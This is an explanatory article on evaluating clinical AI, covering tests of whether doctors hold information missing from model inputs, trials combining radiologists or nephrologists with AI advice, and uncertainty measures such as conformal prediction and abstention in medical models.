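A test built from hospital records measures how well a model uses recorded facts. The clinician at the bedside has other facts, but may not use them well. Before a hospital lets a system handle some cases alone, it should find out which cases the clinician's judgement would have improved. Comparing the average accuracy of doctors and models does not show this, because a doctor who is less accurate on average can still know something important that is missing from the model's input.

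### What the inputs leave out

A doctor at the bedside of the breathless 70-year-old with COPD can see whether she finishes her sentences and whether she has to sit upright to breathe. The doctor can also press a thumb into her shin to check for fluid in her legs. Her daughter might mention that she ran out of her heart tablets last week. An hour after the first treatment, a nurse may notice that she is tiring, well before any new result reaches the record. The patient may also have firm views about intensive care, which matter a great deal for what happens next, though not for the diagnosis.

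Some of these facts could become inputs. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. An emergency doctor can ask whether a patient takes them, but the standard risk score for bleeding from the gut does not include them, and the health record may not list them if the patient has rarely seen a doctor.

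Other influences on a clinician are only noise. The same paper cites research on judges in Louisiana, who gave young offenders longer sentences after the state university's football team unexpectedly lost. The results were not in the case files, but they had nothing to do with the offenders. A doctor's hunch could reflect either information or noise, so a useful test has to separate the two.

### Meehl's broken leg

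In 1954, the psychologist Paul Meehl described the best case for human judgement. Suppose a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but somebody then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would override the formula, and no formula could include every rare event of this kind.

Meehl also collected evidence in favour of statistical prediction. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) notes that statistical predictions usually match or beat those of human experts. In 1989, Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl argued that clinicians who are free to override a formula see too many "broken legs", or exceptions, and that their wrong corrections outnumber their right ones.

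In an invented example, a score gives the right answer for 900 of 1,000 patients, and 20 of its 100 errors involve a patient with a real "broken leg". A doctor who overrides the score only for those 20 reduces the errors to 80. A second doctor also overrides it for 50 other patients who seem unusual. The score was right about 45 of them, so this doctor makes 120 errors, more than the score alone. If both kinds of error are equally bad, overriding helps only when more than half of the overrides are right.

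Both sides of this argument can be correct about the same doctors, who may have valuable facts and still use them too freely.

### The indistinguishability test

Rohan Alur, Manish Raghavan and Devavrat Shah at MIT developed a test for such facts, working with doctors at Yale on the medical version. It starts with patients whose inputs are identical. Any model that uses only those inputs, however sophisticated, must treat these patients alike. If the doctors' decisions still predict which of them will come to harm, the doctors are using something that the inputs lack. The test tries to reject the opposite assumption:

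P(outcome | inputs, doctor's decision) = P(outcome | inputs)

Suppose 200 patients arrive with bleeding from the gut. One hundred of them have identical inputs, and a score rates them as high risk. The other hundred share a different set of inputs, and the score rates them as low risk. Doctors see all the patients and decide whom to admit.

| Score and doctors' decision | Patients | Needed urgent treatment |
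|---|---|---|
| High, admitted | 65 | 52 (80%) |
| High, sent home | 35 | 8 (23%) |
| Low, admitted | 50 | 5 (10%) |
| Low, sent home | 50 | 5 (10%) |

Among the high-score patients, 60% needed treatment. If the doctors had added no information, the rate would have been about 60% both for those they admitted and for those they sent home. Among the low-score patients, the doctors' choices about whom to admit were no better than chance.

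The next table compares three policies. The score on its own admits every high-score patient and sends every low-score patient home.

| Who decides | Unnecessary admissions | Wrongly sent home | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Doctors | 58 | 13 | 71 |
| Doctors for high scores, score for low scores | 13 | 18 | 31 |

The doctors make more errors than the score, but combining the two produces the fewest errors. The combination also sends home the most patients who needed treatment, so a hospital that considers a missed bleed far worse than an unnecessary admission might prefer the score. The test shows where doctors have extra information, and the hospital has to decide separately how to use it.

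#### Pairing patients and swapping decisions

Real groups of identical patients are often tiny, so the 2023 version of the test works with pairs.

1. Pair each patient with another who has the same inputs, or the most similar ones available.
2. Count the doctors' errors.
3. Toss a coin for each pair and, on heads, swap the two patients' decisions. Count the errors again.
4. Repeat the third step many times. The share of these shuffled versions that do at least as well as the real decisions is roughly the p-value, the chance of such a good result if doctors had no extra information.

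Swapping the doctor's decisions between two patients matters only if both the decisions and the outcomes differed. If the doctor admitted the patient who needed treatment and sent the other home, the swap turns two right decisions into two wrong ones.

### The gastrointestinal bleeding study

Alur and colleagues applied this test to 3,617 emergency patients with acute bleeding from the gut, seen at three hospitals in one health system between 2014 and 2018. The Glasgow-Blatchford score rates such patients from 0 to 23 using nine inputs: two blood results (urea nitrogen and haemoglobin), blood pressure, pulse, sex, and whether the patient has heart failure, has liver disease, has black stools or fainted with the bleed. According to guidelines, patients who score 0 or 1 can safely go home.

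The researchers counted an admission as correct if the patient needed an urgent procedure to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days. They counted a discharge as wrong if the patient died or had to return to hospital within 30 days. By this standard, about 42% of patients needed admission, and the doctors admitted 86%.

| Rule | Admitted | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
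| Doctors' own decisions | 86% | 99% | 24% | 55% |
| Admit if score is above 1 | 80% | 98% | 33% | 60% |
| Admit if score is above 2 | 73% | 97% | 43% | 66% |
| Admit if score is above 7 | 40% | 73% | 84% | 79% |

The doctors appear to have used information beyond the score's nine inputs, even though the score was more accurate overall. The researchers formed 1,808 pairs of patients with the same or similar inputs and checked what would happen if the doctors' decisions were swapped within each pair. Swapping would have added errors in 66 pairs and removed them in only 4. Without extra information, the numbers should have been about equal. Some pairs were not exact matches, but among the 1,000 closest pairs, all identical on the nine inputs, swapping would have added errors in 42 and removed them in 2. Random swapping almost never did as well as the doctors' actual decisions (p < 0.001).

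So no model limited to these nine inputs could have captured everything the doctors knew, though a model with more inputs might have. The test does not show which facts were missing, and some of them, such as a prescription for blood thinners, may have been elsewhere in the record.

A more serious doubt is that admission itself may make a procedure more likely, because admitted patients are closer to the people who perform procedures. The doctors' decisions would then predict the outcome even if they contained no information. Alur and colleagues point out that a gastrointestinal specialist, not the emergency doctor, usually decided on the procedure, and that they could see which discharged patients came back. Both facts reduce the problem but do not remove it.

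#### Patients whom no available model can separate

The 2,893 training patients had 669 different combinations of the nine inputs, most of them shared by only a handful of people. With groups this small, the data can show that doctors add information on average, but not for which patients. Grouping patients by their score gives larger groups, but a better model might separate the patients within each group.

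Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024), in *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, found a compromise. They chose a whole class of models and formed groups within which none of those models could predict the outcome much better than a constant guess. Formally, for every model f in the class:

|covariance of f(inputs) and outcome, within the group| ≤ α

where α is a small number. Their class contained every decision tree that asks at most three questions in a row, and it left seven groups. On 724 new patients, the doctors' decisions still predicted outcomes within these groups, more strongly in some than in others.

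The paper also proves how much this information is worth. Mean squared error is the average squared gap between a predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 or 0. Within a group, a simple prediction from the doctors' decisions beats every model in the class by at least:

4 × (covariance of decision and outcome)² − 2α

For the invented high-score patients above, the covariance is 0.52 − 0.65 × 0.60 = 0.13. If α is close to zero, using the doctors' decisions therefore reduces the error from 0.24 by at least 0.068.

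Adding the doctors' decisions actually produced a much smaller gain, lowering the error from 0.144 to 0.136, which was not statistically significant. The evidence that doctors had extra information is therefore stronger than the evidence that using it everywhere would help. Leaving the decision to doctors in only one of the seven groups would have automated 86% of decisions and cut the false positive rate from 77.0% to 53.6%. But sensitivity would also have fallen from 99.7% to 97.4%, below the 99% minimum in guidelines for automated rules.

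#### The same test on chest X-rays

In *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024) applied the method to 500 chest X-rays and eight leading image models. The task was to detect atelectasis, a partial or complete collapse of the lung. Three radiologists did no better than the models overall. But all eight models reported the condition in the same 148 patients (29.6%), and among them the radiologists could partly tell who really had it.

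The published rates imply that 106 of those patients had the condition and 42 did not. One radiologist correctly cleared 18 of the 42 but missed 17 of the 106, making 41 errors in total, compared with 42 for the models. The radiologist's extra information barely changed the number of errors, but it replaced some false positives with false negatives.

The radiologists had only the X-ray, so any information they added came from reading the same image differently, not from the patient's history. The reference diagnosis was the majority vote of five other radiologists, so some of what looks like added information could be a habit that radiologists share.

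### Giving radiologists more information

If doctors and models each have information the other lacks, giving doctors the model's prediction should help. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 radiologists and 324 past cases. All the radiologists saw the chest X-ray, and depending on the round they also received an AI prediction, the clinical history, both or neither. The history contained the treating doctor's reason for requesting the X-ray, vital signs and laboratory results. It can matter a good deal, because a cloudy patch is more likely to be pneumonia if the patient has a persistent cough and more likely to be cancer if not.

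The AI model used only the image, while the five experienced chest specialists who provided the reference answers had both the image and the history. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and central chest.

The patient history reduced the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the reference by 4.0%, or about one percentage point out of 22. Part of this small gain may come from giving the radiologists the same material as the specialists. AI predictions did not significantly improve the radiologists' performance on average, although the model's AUROC of 0.85 was better than that of 78% of them. An ideal combination of the radiologists' and the model's predictions would have reached 0.88.

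The radiologists did take the model into account, moving their estimates 18% closer to its predictions. These estimates improved when the model was confident that a finding was absent and got worse when it was uncertain.

#### Why more information made some answers worse

Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how people revise probabilities:

log-odds with AI = b × evidence from the AI + d × log-odds without AI

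A radiologist who combined the evidence perfectly would have b = d = 1 and would count only the part of the AI's evidence that their own reading had not covered. The best-fitting estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, so the radiologists gave the AI too little weight. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) found the same underweighting in a separate experiment, in which the AI gave a qualitative recommendation instead of a precise probability.

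Underweighting the AI's prediction would only have made the benefit smaller. The harm came from also treating the prediction as independent evidence, when the radiologist and the AI had assessed the same image. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients, a radiologist thinks it 60% likely in this one, and the AI's prediction is 30%. Because 30% is well above 10%, a radiologist who treats the prediction as separate evidence becomes more confident, and with the estimated weights the 60% rises to about 67%. But if the AI's lower estimate is based on the same shadow, the radiologist should probably become less confident.

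*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) concludes from theory that extra information never harms an ideal reasoner on average, but can harm one who ignores the overlap between sources. Agarwal and colleagues found that most cases were best left to either the radiologist or the AI alone, and few to a radiologist with AI help. They estimate that such help would be worth giving far more often if radiologists combined the evidence correctly. Results also varied between radiologists, and 48% did improve with AI.

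### The nephrology trial

AI advice helped much more in a recent trial on kidney disease. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave complex written cases to 97 clinicians, three-quarters of whom were kidney specialists. One group worked alone, while the other answered first, then saw GPT-5's suggestions and could revise. An answer counted as correct if the right diagnosis was among the clinician's first three.

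| Who answered | Correct |
|---|---|
| Clinicians alone | 37.2% |
| Clinicians with GPT-5 | 57.5% |
| GPT-5 alone | 77.1% |

GPT-5 was clearly better than the clinicians on these cases, and its help raised their accuracy by about 20 percentage points. Clinicians corrected 85 of the 178 wrong answers for which GPT-5 had suggested the right diagnosis. Most of the missed benefit came from clinicians who saw the right diagnosis but did not adopt it. There was little sign of automation bias, since only one of 69 right answers became wrong after a bad suggestion.

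Several things may explain why these clinicians gained and the radiologists did not. GPT-5 had a much larger lead over the clinicians than the other AI had over the radiologists. It also offered a named diagnosis, which a specialist can check against the facts of the case, whereas a probability of 40% gives a radiologist nothing to check. The clinicians working alone had no reference material, which made it easier for the AI group to do better. In an earlier trial that Bentegeac and colleagues cite, doctors with a language model scored only 2 percentage points higher than doctors with their usual resources, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than both groups.

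#### What the written cases leave out

Bentegeac and colleagues acknowledge that their cases, like other written cases, contain information curated around a single diagnosis, without the gaps and noise of real records. The clinicians could not see the patient, question a relative or wait two hours to see whether the urine output recovered.

The clinicians and GPT-5 therefore worked from the same case material, so the trial could measure only who reasoned better from it, and GPT-5 clearly did. The trial could not measure how much a kidney specialist adds at the bedside, because it had removed the information that only the specialist would have. The Boston comparison of o1 with two doctors on emergency patients had the same limitation.

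The bedside facts might not have closed a gap of 40 percentage points, and some of what a clinician picks up in person is noise, as the football example shows.

### Diagnosis and management

Management means deciding which tests to order, whether to treat a diagnosed condition and how closely to follow the patient. These decisions often have several reasonable answers. In CNA's *Dr ChatGPT is getting remarkably good at diagnosing health problems*, the physician Andrew Parsons describes two 68-year-old men with the same slow-growing, early prostate cancer. Each can have surgery or radiation, which may cause incontinence and affect sexual function, or be monitored and treated only if the tumour grows. Over 15 years, fewer than 3 in 100 such men die of the cancer whichever they choose, but the cancer is about twice as likely to spread in those who choose monitoring.

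Marcus and Tomas make different decisions, and both are sound. Marcus chooses treatment because he is otherwise healthy and cannot bear to live with an untreated cancer. Tomas chooses monitoring because his advanced heart failure is a more immediate threat to his life and he watched a friend suffer through radiation.

A simple rule shows how values affect such choices even when everyone agrees on the probabilities. Treat if:

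odds of disease > harm of treating without disease / harm of not treating disease

Suppose two patients each have a 20% probability of a disease, or odds of 1 to 4. The first considers a missed disease nine times as bad as unnecessary treatment, so their threshold for treatment is odds of 1 to 9, and treatment makes sense. The second considers it only twice as bad, so their threshold is 1 to 2, and waiting makes sense. A more accurate diagnostic model would not remove this difference in how they weigh the two harms.

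Parsons argues that a doctor brings knowledge of the person that AI lacks. That is true of a model that receives only laboratory results. But a language model can ask patients what they fear and what they would accept, which a hurried doctor may not do. Parsons supports his argument with two invented patients and does not test whether doctors or AI are better at learning what patients want.

The difference also affects how a hospital measures judgement. If Tomas's cancer later spread, an audit based only on outcomes would count his choice as an error. For decisions like his, a fairer audit would check whether the patient understood the options and whether the choice fitted their stated priorities.

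### Running the test in a hospital

To test clinicians' judgement, a hospital has to record it separately from the model's output. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* calls for independent human and AI decisions on representative cases. In practice, clinicians enter a probability and the fact that influenced them most before they see the model's output. If they see the output first, nobody can tell which part of the judgement was their own.

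The hospital can then sort patients into bands by the model's score and check, within each band, whether patients the clinicians rated as higher risk had worse outcomes. This is the simplest version of the indistinguishability test and can be done in a spreadsheet. It shows whether clinicians add information to this model's score. To learn whether a better model could supply the same information, the hospital needs the stricter versions, which match patients on their inputs or use a whole class of models. Matching works poorly for images, since no two are identical.

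The hospital then measures how much the clinician's judgement adds by fitting one prediction from the model's score alone and another from the score and the clinician's estimate, and comparing the two on new patients. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) uses a similar idea, treating people's unaided decisions as a stand-in for their private information and calculating how much an ideal decision-maker would gain from that information. If the combined prediction is better but clinicians who see the score do no better than they did without it, they have useful information but are combining it badly with the score.

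A test on a small sample can miss real expertise. In the bleeding study, the 100 closest pairs gave a p-value of 0.061, which many researchers would report as not significant. With 250 pairs from the same hospitals, the p-value was 0.003. So a hospital that finds no significant effect in 200 patients has not shown that its doctors' judgement adds no information.

The outcome should depend as little as possible on the decision under test. For example, staff could call every patient after 30 days, including those sent home, and specialists who do not know the original decision could judge whether admission was necessary. The hospital should also log each time a clinician overrides the model, with the reason and the result. Sorting the log by reason may show that overrides based on a named fact, such as a missed medicine, are usually right, while those based on a general impression are right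 less than half the time.

The hospital can add some of those named facts to the model. If blood thinners keep appearing in the log, for example, it can add a question about them to the admission form and retrain the score. It should then repeat the test, because the model will have some of the information that gave doctors their advantage, and the group of patients who still need a doctor's judgement may have changed.

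## Choosing a measure of the model's uncertainty

Tests on past cases show which kinds of patient a model tends to get wrong, but a live system has to recognise a doubtful case before anyone knows the diagnosis. It therefore needs an uncertainty signal, a number that rises when the model is likely to be wrong. Tang and Chen (2026), in *OmniMed-Jev*, point out that two equally accurate models can differ greatly in how well they signal likely mistakes. Staff can use a model's confidence to choose which cases to recheck if it is lower when the model is wrong, but not if it is the same for every case.

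### What each signal can detect

The last three signals in the table apply to language models.

| Signal | What it can detect | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own probability | Findings that fit several listed conditions | Conditions absent from the training data |
| Disagreement among several models | Cases for which the training data left the answer open | Mistakes that all the models share |
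| Distance from the training data | Unusual inputs, such as many missing results | An unfamiliar disease with ordinary-looking inputs |
| Stated confidence | Doubts that the model puts into words | Confident mistakes |
| Agreement across repeated answers | Answers that change from one run to the next | A mistake repeated every time |
| An explicit option to abstain | Missing facts that the model notices | Missing facts that it does not notice |

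Disagreement between models can help distinguish two causes of uncertainty that a single probability cannot separate. Suppose five models, trained on different samples of the same records, assess two patients for pneumonia. For the first patient, all five give a probability of 50%. For the second, they give 95%, 90%, 50%, 10% and 5%. The average is 50% in both cases, but agreement on 50% suggests that the first patient's findings fit two conditions, while the wide spread suggests that the training records included too few patients like the second.

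Entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, puts a number on the difference:

entropy = −sum of p × log₂(p) over all diagnoses

disagreement = entropy of the average prediction − average entropy of the separate predictions

With two possible diagnoses, the result is 0 for the patient on whom the models agree and about 0.5 for the other patient. Running five models takes more computing than running one, and the benefit is uncertain. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker, 2025) cites comparisons in which such methods did not consistently beat the confidence of a single network.

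#### Conditions the model has never seen

A model can confidently misdiagnose a condition that was missing from its training data. For example, it may label a pulmonary embolism as pneumonia when the two look alike in its input data. Five models trained on the same labels may all make this mistake with high confidence, because none of them has learned to recognize pulmonary embolism.

Measuring the distance from the training data can help if the patient's inputs are unusual. The software compares the network's internal numbers for the new patient with those for the training cases, and raises a warning if none are close. It will also raise warnings about harmless differences, such as images from a new scanner, and it will miss an embolism whose inputs look ordinary.

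A developer can test for this weakness by training a version of the model without one known condition, giving it patients who have that condition, and counting how many of them each signal marks as uncertain. The result may be optimistic, since a disease that is really missing from the training data could resemble the conditions in it more closely than the omitted condition does.

### Conformal prediction

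Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible diagnoses, with a guarantee about how often the set contains the true one. A hospital could set that rate at 90% of patients, for example. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) describes a simple version that works with any trained model.

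1. Collect 99 calibration cases, which are cases with known diagnoses that the model did not see in training.
2. Give each case a score of 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the one in position (number of cases + 1) × target, rounded up. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the hospital takes the 90th smallest score.
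4. If that score is 0.85, keep every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.15 for a new patient.

| Pneumonia | Heart failure | COPD | Set | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.03 | Pneumonia | One diagnosis |
| 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 | Pneumonia, heart failure | Flag |

The method works because a new patient from the same population is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. The new patient brings the number of scores to 100, so there is a 90% chance that this patient's score is among the 90 smallest. The guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but a poor model produces large sets that are of little use to a doctor.

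The 90% is also an average over all the calibration samples the hospital might have drawn. With only 99 cases, a particular hospital's rate will usually lie between about 84% and 95%. More calibration cases would narrow this range.

#### What an average of 90% can hide

Suppose 950 of 1,000 patients have common conditions and 50 have rare ones. If the set contains the true diagnosis for 92% of the common cases and 52% of the rare ones, it is right for 874 + 26 = 900 patients, or 90%. The 90% guarantee would still hold if the set were wrong for all 50 rare cases, provided it was right for 900 of the common ones.

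Mehrtens and colleagues found this pattern in images of seven skin conditions. The sets met the overall target but contained the true diagnosis more often than intended for ordinary moles and less often than intended for the other six, including melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer.

The guarantee also doesn't apply separately to the patients who get a single diagnosis. Mehrtens and colleagues give an example with two possible diagnoses and a 90% target.

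| System | One diagnosis, correct | Both diagnoses | One diagnosis, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 10% | 10% |
| B | 0% | 90% | 10% |

Both systems meet the target, but system B is wrong whenever it gives a single diagnosis. So a hospital that lets software decide the single-diagnosis cases must measure the error rate in those cases separately.

*A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examines a system that released a patient without human review if the prediction set contained only "survives". The study used 123 patients with lung cancer, 28 of whom died within two years. At first the system released nobody. The researchers then adjusted the model's probabilities for the death rate in this group, a correction much like the one for prevalence described earlier, and the share of patients needing review fell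 to 43%. The sets still contained the true outcome for 91% of patients, but the system released 39% of those who died.

One remedy is to calculate a separate threshold for each outcome. This cut the share of deaths released to 1.7%, but 96% of patients then needed review. The calibration groups contained about seven deaths on average, too few to set a useful threshold. A 90% target requires at least nine calibration cases of the condition, because with eight the threshold would be the ninth smallest score, which does not exist. If a condition affects 5% of patients, a hospital needs about 180 calibration cases to expect nine with that condition, and many more for a precise threshold.

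#### When the patients change

The guarantee assumes that new patients come from the same population as the calibration cases. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) reports results for chronic kidney disease models applied to patients from a different collection of records. The sets were meant to contain the true answer for 90% of patients but did so for only 22–25%. Two of the models gave a single answer in at least 99% of cases, which would have looked decisive to a clinician who saw only the output, but about three-quarters of those answers were wrong.

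A change in how common each disease is can break the guarantee even if the images look the same. Mehrtens and colleagues showed this with microscope images of tissue that might contain cancer. The guarantee also failed on images from two hospitals that had contributed no training data, and recalculating the threshold with 1,000 images from those hospitals restored it. Recalibration does not make the model more accurate, so the prediction sets usually get larger. It also requires new cases with known diagnoses, which may take months to collect.

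### The curve of error against coverage

Coverage is the share of cases that the system decides itself. To compare uncertainty signals, a team sorts the test cases from most to least certain and calculates the error rate at each level of coverage. The figures below are for a hypothetical model that makes 150 errors in 1,000 cases.

| Coverage | Cases decided | Errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
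| 100% | 1,000 | 150 | 15% |
| 80% | 800 | 72 | 9% |
| 60% | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| 40% | 400 | 12 | 3% |

A useless signal would leave the error rate at about 15% at every level of coverage, while a perfect one would remove all 150 errors first and bring the rate to zero at 85% coverage. If the error rate rises as coverage falls, the model's confidence is higher on its mistakes than on its correct answers.

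Researchers often summarise the whole curve by the area under it, but a hospital will operate at one level of coverage, and two signals with the same area can perform differently at that level. An overall curve can also hide large differences between individual conditions.

#### Abstaining on uncertain intensive-care cases

*An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner, 2026) tested models that predicted 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from their chest X-rays and health records. The models abstained on the cases with the highest entropy. The researchers calculated the AUROC for the remaining cases at many levels of coverage and summarised the results as the area under the curve of AUROC against coverage. The table shows some of the results for their main model.

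| Condition | Share of training patients | AUROC, all cases | AUROC with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke and related disease | 8% | 0.856 | 0.560 |
| Diabetes with complications | 12% | 0.855 | 0.676 |
| COPD | 16% | 0.742 | 0.717 |
| Heart failure | 31% | 0.792 | 0.842 |
| Acute kidney failure | 32% | 0.761 | 0.804 |

Across all 25 conditions, the average fell from 0.739 to 0.705. Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the failures to overconfidence about the rarer conditions. They measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. For stroke, the gap was 0.9 percentage points across all patients but 51 points among those who had had a stroke. The overall figure was low because most patients had not had one.

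These results need careful reading because both measures can look bad even when a model is well calibrated. For example, a hypothetical model might sort 1,000 patients into two groups.

| Predicted risk of stroke | Patients | Strokes |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 100 | 45 |
| 4% | 900 | 36 |

The system's probabilities are exactly right. If it abstains on the 100 patients with the less certain prediction, the AUROC falls from 0.75 to 0.5, because it cannot rank the other 900. But abstaining still helps, because doctors now see 45 of the 81 patients with strokes. Answering "no stroke" for the remaining 900 patients is wrong 4% of the time, compared with 8.1% for all 1,000, although the system still clears the other 36 patients with strokes. Some of the fall in AUROC in the intensive-care study may have the same cause, so a hospital should also count the patients with each condition whom the system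 would wrongly clear.

#### What reweighting repaired

Lechuga López and colleagues then retrained the models to give more weight to mistakes on patients with rarer conditions. Calibration improved among patients with those conditions. The main model's average AUROC with abstention rose from 0.705 to 0.764, while its ordinary AUROC hardly changed. The benefit varied by condition and was rarely statistically significant for any single one. But the overall calibration error rose from 2.1 to 4.9 percentage points, probably because the heavier weights pushed some predicted probabilities above the true risk.

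They also tried temperature scaling, a common correction that divides all of a model's raw scores by one number. This made almost no difference to abstention. When there are two possible answers, temperature scaling raises or lowers the model's confidence in every prediction without changing how the predictions rank by confidence, so the model still abstains on the same cases first.

To check calibration for each condition, a team can group all patients by their predicted probability of having it and compare each group's average prediction with the share who had it. If 40% of patients with a predicted risk of around 20% have the condition, the model underestimates the risk in that range, whatever its overall calibration error.

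#### Wider gaps between groups of patients

Abstention can also increase inequality between groups. In this invented example, all 1,000 patients have fluid around a lung, and the model has learned to use a chest drain as a shortcut for detecting it.

| Group | Patients | Accuracy, all cases | Confident cases | Accuracy, confident cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 900 | 90% | 500 | 98% |
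| Without a drain | 100 | 50% | 40 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 86% | 540 | 94% |

Overall accuracy improves, but it gets worse for patients without a drain, because the model confidently reports that many of them have no fluid.

*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) found that abstaining can widen gaps in accuracy between groups. It tested models on five datasets, including 156,848 chest X-rays labelled for fluid around the lung. Overall accuracy always rose as the models abstained more, but on the X-rays, accuracy for the worst-served group sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell. In a task about the meaning of sentences, answering only the half of cases where the model was most confident raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group, and from 77% to 95% for the next worst.

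They also proved that, under certain assumptions about the distribution of confidence, abstention helps a group if the model is right about it more than half the time without abstention, and harms it otherwise. Their remedy was to first train the models for similar accuracy in every group. Adding abstention then improved accuracy for all groups. This training requires developers to know who belongs to each group in the training data, so it cannot protect a group that nobody has identified.

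### Signals from language models

A language model writes its answer in small pieces of text called tokens and calculates a probability for each. These give the probability of a particular wording, not of a diagnosis, which can be worded in several ways. Suppose a model gives 40% to "pneumonia", 25% to "chest infection" and 15% to "infection of the lung". Together, the three wordings give roughly the same diagnosis a probability of 80%, twice that of the most likely wording.

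Tang and Chen modified a medical model to give a probability for each option on a supplied list instead of writing its answer. In three of four types of task, the mismatch between its probabilities and the outcomes was 9 to 126 times smaller than for a conventional version, with similar accuracy. Their model also received more detailed training signals, so the new output format may not explain the whole improvement. The probabilities cover only the listed options, so the model still can't assign a probability to a diagnosis missing from the list.

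Hospitals often cannot use token probabilities because some companies do not release them for their reasoning models. *Just how sure are you?* (2026) notes that the probabilities also become less reliable after a model has been trained on human feedback, as most chatbots have been. Asking the model how sure it is works with any system, but the model generates its reply the same way it generates any other text. Tang and Chen conclude from their review of medical studies that neither token probabilities nor stated confidence reveals much about whether an answer is right.

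Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times and measure how often the answers agree. If eight of ten answers name pulmonary embolism, even in different words, the agreement is 80%. This takes ten times the computing, and if the model has learned something false, it can give the same wrong answer every time. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* (2026) collected 27 methods based on token probabilities, stated confidence or repeated answers, which a hospital can compare on its own cases.

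#### Agreement across different instructions

Varying a model's instructions can reveal uncertainty that repeating the same instructions would not. Rajesh, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Recommend and Defer in Underrepresented Epilepsy Care*, did this for children with epilepsy in Uganda. A language model proposed drug treatments, compared them with what the local doctors had prescribed, and revised its instructions over 15 rounds. The researchers kept the five best versions of the instructions and combined the treatments suggested under each. Each version produced three treatments, weighted 0.85, 0.11 and 0.04 in order of preference.

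If the five versions have equal weight, and four rank a treatment first while one ranks it second, its probability is 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.11, or about 70%. If only three rank it first and the others leave it out, its probability is 0.6 × 0.85, or 51%.

The system's precision was 95% on the half of cases where it was most confident, and 99% on the most confident quarter. These figures measure agreement with the doctor's prescription, not whether the seizures stopped. If the model makes the same routine mistake as the local doctors, it will give the wrong answer with high confidence, and the test will count that answer as correct.

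#### MedAbstain

*Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) tested the remaining signal, an explicit option to abstain. Its benchmark, MedAbstain, contains about 2,000 medical exam questions. Each question has four versions, with or without its most important fact and with or without an option to abstain. The researchers measured how often models abstained and used conformal prediction to measure the models' uncertainty, where a larger set of answers indicates more doubt.

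Adding the option increased uncertainty much more than removing the fact did. Larger models, example questions and instructions to reason step by step made little difference. Part of the increase may occur simply because the extra option is one more answer that can enter the set. Even so, a developer can add the option with almost no effort.

Human reviewers then examined 49 questions with a missing fact, answered by models from the Qwen family.

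| | Abstaining was appropriate | Answering was reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Model abstained | 5 | 2 |
| Model answered | 33 | 9 |

Five of the seven abstentions were justified, a precision of 71%, but the models abstained in only 5 (13%) of the 38 cases that called for it. Abstaining was appropriate for 78% of the questions, so a model that abstained at random would have had about the same precision. With only seven abstentions, the true precision could be anywhere from about 36% to 92%.

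The instructions may have made the models less likely to abstain, because they stated that one option was correct and asked the model to make its "best effort" to choose it. This fits the earlier finding that GPT-4o recognised far more unanswerable questions once it was told that some existed. A hospital should therefore tell the model when to abstain, and test that exact wording on cases with a fact removed.

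### COMPOSER: a sepsis system that rejects unfamiliar cases

*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”* (Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues, 2021) describes COMPOSER, a sepsis prediction model developed at the University of California San Diego that checks whether each patient is familiar enough for a prediction. The model condenses the patient's data into a short list of numbers and compares them with two stored collections, one from patients with sepsis and one from patients without it. If the patient does not resemble either closely enough, for example because many results are missing, COMPOSER reports "indeterminate" and gives no risk score.

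In tests on data from two health systems, the system rejected about 20% of assessments of patients without sepsis and 8% of assessments of patients with it. Typically, only about 1% of sepsis patients had every relevant assessment rejected, so refusing to predict rarely caused the system to miss a sepsis patient entirely.

In intensive care at the second health system, COMPOSER produced 86% fewer false alarms per patient-hour than an ordinary neural network, but the share of alarms that were correct was similar, at 24.3% compared with 23.0%. If both figures count the same alarms, COMPOSER must also have removed many correct ones, perhaps repeat alarms for the same patients. The two models also differed in other ways, so the comparison does not show how much of the reduction came from rejecting unfamiliar cases.

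#### Results in two emergency departments

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, studied 6,217 sepsis patients seen at two San Diego emergency departments in the 705 days before the model, COMPOSER, began sending alerts and the 145 days afterwards. The alerts went to nurses, who told a doctor immediately in just over half of cases.

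| Outcome | Before | Expected without COMPOSER | With COMPOSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital | 10.3% | 11.4% | 9.5% |
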